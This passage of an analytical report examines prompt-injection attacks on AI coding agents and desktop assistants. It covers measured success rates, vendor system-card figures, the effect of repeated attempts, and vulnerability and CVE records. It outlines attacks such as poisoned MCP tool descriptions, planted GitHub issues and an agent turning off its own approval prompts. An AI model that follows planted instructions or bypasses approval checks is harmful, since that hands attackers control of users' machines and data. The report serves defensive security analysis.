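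The comparison also covers only one project. In Cursor's Auto mode, where the editor picks the model, the rate varied from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects, a range as wide as the gap between the two editors for Claude. The study is therefore good evidence that the editor can matter as much as the model, but weaker evidence that it usually matters more.

The rates are probably higher than most users would have faced. The user in the test told the agent to follow the rule file and let it run every command without asking. A partial match could also count as a success. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

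On the other hand, the planted instructions used plain language, and a real attacker could try harder to disguise them. Liu and colleagues tested how much wording matters with 20 of the attacks. Between 15 and 19 succeeded each time they changed the user's request, but the number ranged from 0 to 19 when they changed how the planted instruction was presented. A success rate therefore reflects the particular set of attacks, whose wording the attacker chooses, as much as the model.

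Blocking terminal commands would not have solved the problem either. In another test, the planted text contained instructions to put the commands in a source file instead, and the agent wrote a file with matching code in 277 of 314 attempts.

### Seven programs and four attacks

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues compared more programs using fewer attacks. They connected each program to an MCP server with poisoned tool descriptions. The descriptions contained instructions to read private files, log the user's tool calls, create a link that hid its real destination, or download and run a script.

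| Program | Model | Read files | Log tool calls | Disguised link | Run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
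| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, by default | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

Three programs used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had a different weak point. The software around the model explains some of the difference. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a terminal, where the disguised link didn't work, so they were safe from that attack whatever the model did. Continue created the link but showed its real address when the user hovered over it.

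Four programs avoided running the script because the model refused to download it. Huang and colleagues call this reliance on the model a critical gap, because the programs themselves had no way to stop the download. A user who switched to a model less likely to refuse might lose the protection without noticing.

Cursor's poor result is weak evidence about any particular model, because Cursor could choose between several. Cursor and Cline also ran the script only when the tester explicitly told them to, which makes that attack less like an ordinary injection. The study gives each combination a label instead of a success rate, so readers can't tell how often a blocked attack would have worked on another try.

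### Rates in 2026

AI companies now publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026). Those for OpenAI's models come from NeuralTrust, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Where a source gives the share of attacks that failed, the table shows the share that succeeded.

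| Model | Type of attack | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
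| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Through connectors (links to outside services) | 0.0% | NeuralTrust |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Through function calls | 9.0% | NeuralTrust |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | 2.87% | Cross |

The coding rates, around 2% or less, are far below the rates of more than 40% that Liu and colleagues measured in 2025. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the different methods probably don't explain the whole drop.

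The same model can still do well on one test and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but followed some when it operated a graphical interface. GPT-6 Sol followed about one indirect attack in 35, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The indirect rate is much more relevant to desktop users.

Newer models don't always have lower attack success rates. On coding, the rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8, most likely because the second test was harder. The second test used adaptive attacks, which the attacker changed in response to the model's behaviour.

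Researchers also disagree about whether Anthropic's June 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, resist prompt injection better than earlier models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula argues in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic's reassuring summary obscured this.

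Both claims can be right, because a model can set a record on one benchmark and still do worse than its predecessor on another. In Anthropic's summary, Mythos 5 falls between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on tests of coding and computer use.

Developers report that their later models have improved again. In September 2026, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model on an external test of indirect injection, and OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

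### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
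|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

An agent may read many thousands of files and web pages before it encounters 100 attempted attacks, because most contain no injection.

It is also only an assumption that attempts are independent, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that it can be badly wrong. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give about a 79% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and near certainty in 200. The actual rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. The 17.8% was probably an average over easy and hard cases, and every attempt failed in some of the hard ones.

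A model with a 1% attack success rate might follow any attack one time in 100, or it might always follow one attack in 100 and never the others. In the second case, repeating a failed attack gains nothing, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time.

A model's own resistance gives partial protection. In its 2025 review, GitHub found that models often didn't follow planted instructions right away, and that Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist them. But the researcher could still trick it reliably after adjusting the wording. VS Code had set the model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary, to 0. This made the model more consistent for programmers but also made a working attack easier to repeat.

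Attackers can install the same editor, choose the same model and test different wordings on their own computer, so that the victim receives only the version that worked. The victim's project and request will be different, so the attack may still fail, but its chance of success could be much higher than the average success rate in a system card.

Whether failures are independent matters less when one planted text reaches many people. If 10,000 agents read a popular project and 1% of them follow the instruction in it, the attacker gets 100 victims, whether or not the agents' failures are related.

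### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent defence against prompt injection, however rarely attacks succeed. David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre warns that security professionals often treat the two problems as alike, which can undermine their defences.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker doesn't have. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who made the request. A model can't make that check reliably, so developers should assume that an attacker will sometimes control it. The attacker could then do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow.

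He concludes from this that developers should put most of their effort into limits that don't depend on a model. He likes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges. An assistant reading an invitation from a stranger would lose access to any tool that the stranger shouldn't control. The rule is simple, but a coding agent that followed it would lose its terminal whenever it read a stranger's bug report, which is often when the developer wants it to run a test.

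David C also advises against filters that search for known malicious phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He thinks a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

A low injection rate doesn't protect a computer the way a long random password does, even if the rate keeps falling. An attacker's chance of guessing the password is negligible, and no clever choice of guesses improves it. But an attacker can search for wording that works on a model, so a low average rate doesn't rule out an attack that nearly always succeeds. David C's conclusion therefore still holds for the 2026 models, even though their rates are much lower than those of the models available when he wrote.

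### How better models still reduce the risk

Lowering an attack's success rate helps even if the rate stays above zero. By the formula above, cutting it from 1% to 0.1% means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps most against attackers who spread one crude instruction widely without testing it first. The plain instructions that worked so often in 2025 would probably fail much more often against a current model.

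More failures also give defenders more chances to notice an attack. David C recommends recording tool calls and investigating those that fail, because attackers usually need to refine their methods. An attacker who tests the attack elsewhere first leaves fewer traces, but small differences on the victim's computer may still cause some failures.

A resistant model can also protect users from an undiscovered flaw in the shell. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiment, the assistant's tool would fetch any address, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never used it for the attacker. A company can also improve a model on its own servers and protect every program that uses it, including those whose users rarely install updates.

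A model's own resistance only helps when the attack requires the model to do something it could recognise as wrong. It would have done little against the innocent-looking map request in Koi Security's attack on Claude Desktop, and nothing against the local pages that could read files through Codex's browser.

Users and vendors may also respond to safer models by giving them more freedom. GitHub suggests that VS Code may eventually need fewer confirmations as models advance. That would be reasonable, but it would offset some of the safety gain. If the success rate falls tenfold while agents handle ten times as many planted instructions without anyone checking, the number of successful attacks stays the same.

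## Why recorded vulnerabilities cluster in the shell

Many recorded flaws in AI software are in the code around the model, so attackers could exploit them even if the model ignored every planted instruction. Two 2026 studies counted such flaws in open-source projects. Many of those projects are libraries and servers that developers build into other programs, so the counts describe AI software in general. The evidence on desktop shells still comes mostly from individual cases.

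### Familiar weaknesses in 295 advisories

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub's database of security advisories for terms such as "llm", "claude" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, covering 133 software packages.

Code injection was the most common weakness in the advisories, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Deserialisation means rebuilding a program's data from a file or message, and a program that does this unsafely may run code hidden in it. Cross-site scripting (XSS) appeared 19 times and path traversal 18. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of weakness specific to language models.

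The method made a new type of vulnerability hard to find, because people who write advisories choose from the existing CWE catalogue. The catalogue has an entry for prompt injection, but it wasn't among the ten most common. Advisories also have no field to record whether a model was involved, so the researchers had to work this out by reading about each package.

To see what the CWE labels missed, two of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen advisories and sorted them by OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications. An advisory could have more than one label.

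| Risk | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A model, tool or software component from elsewhere is unsafe | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has too much power or independence | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developers didn't intend | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data gets out | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | An attacker can use up computing power or money | 17 |
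| Improper output handling | The program uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or looks up | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The system that finds related documents is unsafe | 1 |

The 44% for supply chain partly reflects the choice of database. GitHub's advisories cover packages that other developers install, so almost any flaw in those packages is a supply-chain risk.

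The combinations of vulnerability types are more informative about application shells. Of the 18 prompt injection cases, ten also involved improper output handling, ten involved excessive agency, and seven involved both. In those seven, an attacker could influence the model's output, the program didn't check it, and a powerful tool acted on it. Attacks on desktop assistants often follow the same steps. The CWE labels cover only part of this. Five of the 18 cases had the command injection label and four had the XSS label.

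### Forty-one flaws that needed a model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asked how many flaws an attacker could exploit only with a language model's help. They searched three public databases for flaws in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and collected 2,888.

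Five security researchers traced how each attack worked. They judged 116 of the flaws relevant to language models, but in 75 of these the model played no part in the attack. For example, a flaw in the chat program Open WebUI let an attacker misuse file paths through an ordinary request. The other 41, or 1.4% of the original 2,888, needed a model to produce some text or make a choice. Ma and colleagues named the dataset LiLCVE, after "LLM-in-the-loop".

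They also tested whether AI could repair the flaws, using five repair tools with four models each. For each category, the table shows how many of these 20 combinations fixed none of the flaws.

| What the program does with the model's output | Flaws | Combinations that fixed none |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or evaluates it as a formula | 20 | 0 |
| Sends it to a database as a query | 7 | 9 |
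| Lets it choose a tool or the tool's arguments | 7 | 12 |
| Displays it as formatted content | 4 | 15 |
| Parses it or passes it to another part of the program | 3 | 1 |

Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% were critical, compared with only about 20% of Shifat and colleagues' advisories. This doesn't mean that half of all prompt injections are critical, because vulnerability databases rarely include cases where an injection only makes the model write a bad summary. They mostly include cases where the program does something powerful with the model's output, and in almost half of the 41, the program runs that output as code.

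A repair counted as successful only if it blocked the attack and left the program working. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the 75 flaws that didn't need a model. The best combination, which used GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired just over half. That model is now well behind the newest ones, so current tools would probably do better.

When a tool failed, it most often produced a patch that kept the program working but left part of the attack open. For example, the chat program ChuanhuChatGPT displayed a model's HTML without sanitising it. The AI's patch escaped HTML in the usual place, but messages that were already formatted skipped that code. The developers' patch sanitised every message at the last step before display. AnythingLLM's and DeepChat's developers had made much the same mistake as the AI, protecting one route and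 missing another.

In another case, a model wrote database queries for LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data. The AI's patch rejected any query with a dangerous word in it, which also stopped harmless queries that contained the word. The developers instead made the database block the dangerous operations.

Ma and colleagues tested the patches with preset malicious outputs instead of a live model, so each patch had to keep the program safe even after the model had been misled. Exploiting any of the 41 flaws in the dataset required a model, but developers patched all of them in the surrounding software.

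### Old weaknesses in a new proportion

Prompt injection appears in 18% of the advisories studied by Shifat and colleagues, while only 1.4% of the flaws studied by Ma and colleagues needed a model. The figures differ partly because Shifat and colleagues kept only advisories that mentioned language models, while Ma and colleagues began with every recorded flaw in their 230 components, and most of those flaws had nothing to do with language models. Also, an attack labeled as prompt injection may have been possible without a model.

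Both studies found familiar types of weakness, but Ma and colleagues showed that the mix changes when an attack needs a model. The 75 flaws that could be exploited without a model resembled those in ordinary software, and many were path traversal, XSS or resource exhaustion. Four kinds of injection made up 65.9% of the 41 flaws that required a model.

Much of this clustering probably occurs because developers tend to trust a model's output as if their own program had produced it, though developers weren't asked about their reasoning in either study.

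### Plugin4Shell

A flaw published on 17 September 2026 affected four major coding agents without any prompt injection. AIR, the security company that found the flaw, describes it in *Plugin4Shell*. The four agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, can all install plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace can "pin" a plugin to one reviewed version to keep its developer from later replacing safe code with malicious code.

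The agents requested the pinned version but didn't check which version they had received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code and still report the correct version. The plugin ran with the user's rights, so the attacker could compromise the host. The installation didn't involve the model, so the model couldn't refuse it.

An attacker still had to control the repository of a plugin that people used. That is realistic, since AIR had earlier reported the hijacking of 925 agent add-ons through their repositories. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace, which it says was not affected.

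*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line repair that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

### What the model does in each attack

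Plugin4Shell works without a model. In some other attacks, the model outputs text that does harm when a program displays or parses it. In the rest, the model itself makes the harmful tool call or file edit.

| Model's role | Attack | What the attacker could gain | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plugin4Shell | Host compromise | Claude Code and Codex check the installed version |
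| None | Website links that open DeepChat | Host compromise | Address checks, incomplete at first |
| None | Links in the notes attached to code changes, in three editors | Host compromise | Fixes in all three |
| None | Fake Git program in a project opened in Cursor | Host compromise | Cursor finds Git by itself |
| None | Forged key presses in VS Code | Host compromise | Notebooks no longer forward key presses |
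| None | Local pages in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop | Private files | No fix announced by 30 October 2026 |
| None | False address in GitHub Copilot's preview | Passwords | Fix in version 1.1.29 |
| Carrier | Scripts in AnythingLLM's replies | Host compromise | Sanitiser for arriving replies |
| Carrier | Scripts in DeepChat's diagrams | Host compromise | Several repairs |
| Carrier | Scripts in 5ire's chat window | Host compromise | Repairs to separate components |
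| Carrier | Malicious addresses in three Claude Desktop extensions | Host compromise | Escaping |
| Carrier | Images in Copilot Chat | Private data | Limits on images |
| Decision-maker | Copilot turning off its own approval prompts | Host compromise | Confirmation before sensitive edits |
| Decision-maker | New MCP server in Cursor's settings | Host compromise | Approval for configuration changes |
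| Decision-maker | Hidden instructions in Cursor's built-in browser | Host compromise | Fix on 1 October 2026, details unclear |
| Decision-maker | Calendar event in Claude Desktop | Host compromise | Nothing, because Anthropic declined |
| Decision-maker | Planted issues in VS Code | Access tokens | Confirmation before opening new addresses |

Some cases are hard to classify. In the attack on Claude Desktop's extensions and in the image leaks, the model chose to supply an address, but the harm came from how another part of the program used that address.

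Where vendors have explained their fixes, they changed the program, even when the model had made the harmful decision. A more resistant model would also have stopped some of those attacks, but not the seven in which the model had no role.

By the same test, the model is a decision-maker in only seven of LiLCVE's 41 flaws and a carrier in the other 34. Coding agents probably have a larger share of decision-maker flaws because they choose their own tools, whereas many libraries call a model for one fixed step.

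### Authority, old assumptions and repeated mistakes

A model can act on the computer only through the shell and its tools, so reported host compromises will almost inevitably be traced to them.

The shell's authority makes an ordinary mistake more serious, but it doesn't explain why developers made the mistake. They often kept a design that was reasonable before agents existed, as Marzouk argued about code editors. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six assistants and named GhostApproval. A malicious project could use file-system links to lead an agent outside its permitted folder. These links are a decades-old feature that also played a part in one of Cursor's other flaws. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated GhostApproval high or critical and fixed it.

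Vendors have also repeated each other's mistakes. The security company AISLE found that Cursor, VS Code and Google's editor Antigravity all ran commands hidden in links in commit messages, the notes developers attach to code changes. The commands ran after one click, without warning. AIR likewise attributes Plugin4Shell to a single design error shared by four products.

eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex when they ran automatically in their vendors' own GitHub projects. The three had similar default settings, so other organisations that used those defaults could be exposed in the same way. In Anthropic's case, an instruction planted in a GitHub issue led to remote code execution. These agents were running in automated workflows, so the attack didn't reach a user's desktop.

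Shell flaws may also dominate the records because they are easier to fix. About 80% of the advisories in Shifat and colleagues' study had a fix when the researchers collected the data, but nobody can add one line to a model that makes it ignore every planted instruction. Being easy to fix makes a flaw more likely to be reported, accepted and recorded, but not more common, so the cluster could partly be a result of how people count flaws.

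### What the CVE rules count

According to this objection, vulnerability databases contain many shell flaws because CVEs go to defects that a vendor can fix in a product. When a model follows a planted instruction, that behavior rarely gets a CVE, however often it occurs.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Organisations that assign CVE identifiers should do so whether or not a fix exists, and they may not refuse just because the product uses AI. The rules therefore don't support the simplest explanation for the clustering, which is that they exclude flaws in AI products or flaws without a fix.

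Other rules do make flaws in the shell more likely to be recorded. Under one of them, getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence generally shouldn't count as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule doesn't mention language models, but a model's trained resistance to prompt injection seems to be this kind of defence. Finding wording that misleads a model may therefore not merit a CVE, while a shell's failure to sanitise the model's reply clearly does.

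Under the rules, a well-documented change that a user makes to the default settings also generally shouldn't count as a vulnerability. This supports Anthropic's case for declining LayerX's report, since Anthropic says the user had turned off the approval prompts. Insecure default settings generally should count, so it matters whether an agent could edit settings files without approval by default.

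Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. Every product that uses those functions insecurely gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use them; otherwise, there is only one CVE. Suppose ten editors let the same model run commands without approval. If requiring approval counts as a secure way to use the model, the database could gain ten entries for shell flaws and none for the model.

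The effect on the totals can be large. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a standard for sending web pages. Dozens of affected products received separate CVEs for one flaw, while the standard received a single CVE for the other, although that flaw also affected many products.

Repairs can also distort the CVE count. DeepChat received new CVEs when earlier fixes proved incomplete, whereas Anthropic issued several patches for the flaw in its GitHub workflow and assigned one CVE at the end.

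People who run the CVE system also tend to think CVEs should be assigned to applications. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft guide from its AI working group on when flaws in AI systems should get a CVE. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA takes the same position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA publishes both models and software frameworks, so under this approach it would still receive CVEs for its frameworks but not for its models.

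The practical reason for this view is that a CVE helps users find out whether they need to update something, and users usually have nothing to install when a company retrains a model on its own servers. But using CVE counts to compare the safety of models and shells unfairly favors the models.

### Which findings reach the database

Under the CVE rules, the organisation most directly responsible for a product, often its vendor, gets the first chance to assign a CVE. If it refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, and the flaw is already public, a supervising organisation has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. A vendor therefore can't permanently block a CVE, but someone has to pursue the matter.

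*It's not a bug, it's spec* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for their own tools after a planted instruction changed the file that starts MCP servers. They reasoned that the change needed the user's explicit permission. Kwon, who wrote the paper, objects that users often give this permission just by installing the editor. Other vendors assigned CVEs for similar flaws, so whether an attack appears in the CVE database can depend on which vendor received the report.

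Sometimes no vendor accepts responsibility for an attack. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes one in which a fake error report in Sentry, a service that records software errors, led coding agents to run an attacker's code, even when they had been told to ignore untrusted data. Sentry called a fix at the root "technically not defensible" and blocked one string of text instead. Sentry had only delivered the report, as it was supposed to, and the agents had used tools they were allowed to use, so there is no obvious product to list in a CVE record.

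Bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, also influence what people look for. Cursor considered Mindgard's report about the fake Git program out of scope for a reward, although it later fixed the flaw. Researchers who need to be paid have less reason to look for such flaws. Bounties also affect which programs LiLCVE covers, because its components came from huntr's list of bounty targets. Those targets are open source, so the dataset leaves out closed programs such as Cursor and Claude Desktop.

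The number of records also depends on who assigns them. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVEs in 2026 by August. It is one of more than 530 organisations that can assign them, and it handles many reports for open-source projects, which is another reason DeepChat and 5ire have so many records. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming system and that a larger catalogue doesn't necessarily mean more danger.

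AI bug-finding will probably add to the imbalance. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign CVEs for flaws that their models find in other organisations' products, unless the vendor already assigns its own. The companies must provide evidence that others can reproduce, which is easier for a missing check in a program's code than for an injection that works one time in fifty.

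Vendors also fix some shell flaws without announcing the repair, as Cursor did with its built-in browser, so the databases omit them. The databases therefore undercount both kinds of failure by an unknown amount.

Because of this, CVE counts can't show that shells are weaker than models. The reason to fix shells first is that in most of the known host compromises, a specific change to the shell blocks the attack even if the model is fully misled. This would be true however many similar flaws the databases had missed. The main exception is the calendar attack on Claude Desktop, where a strict block would make the assistant much less useful.
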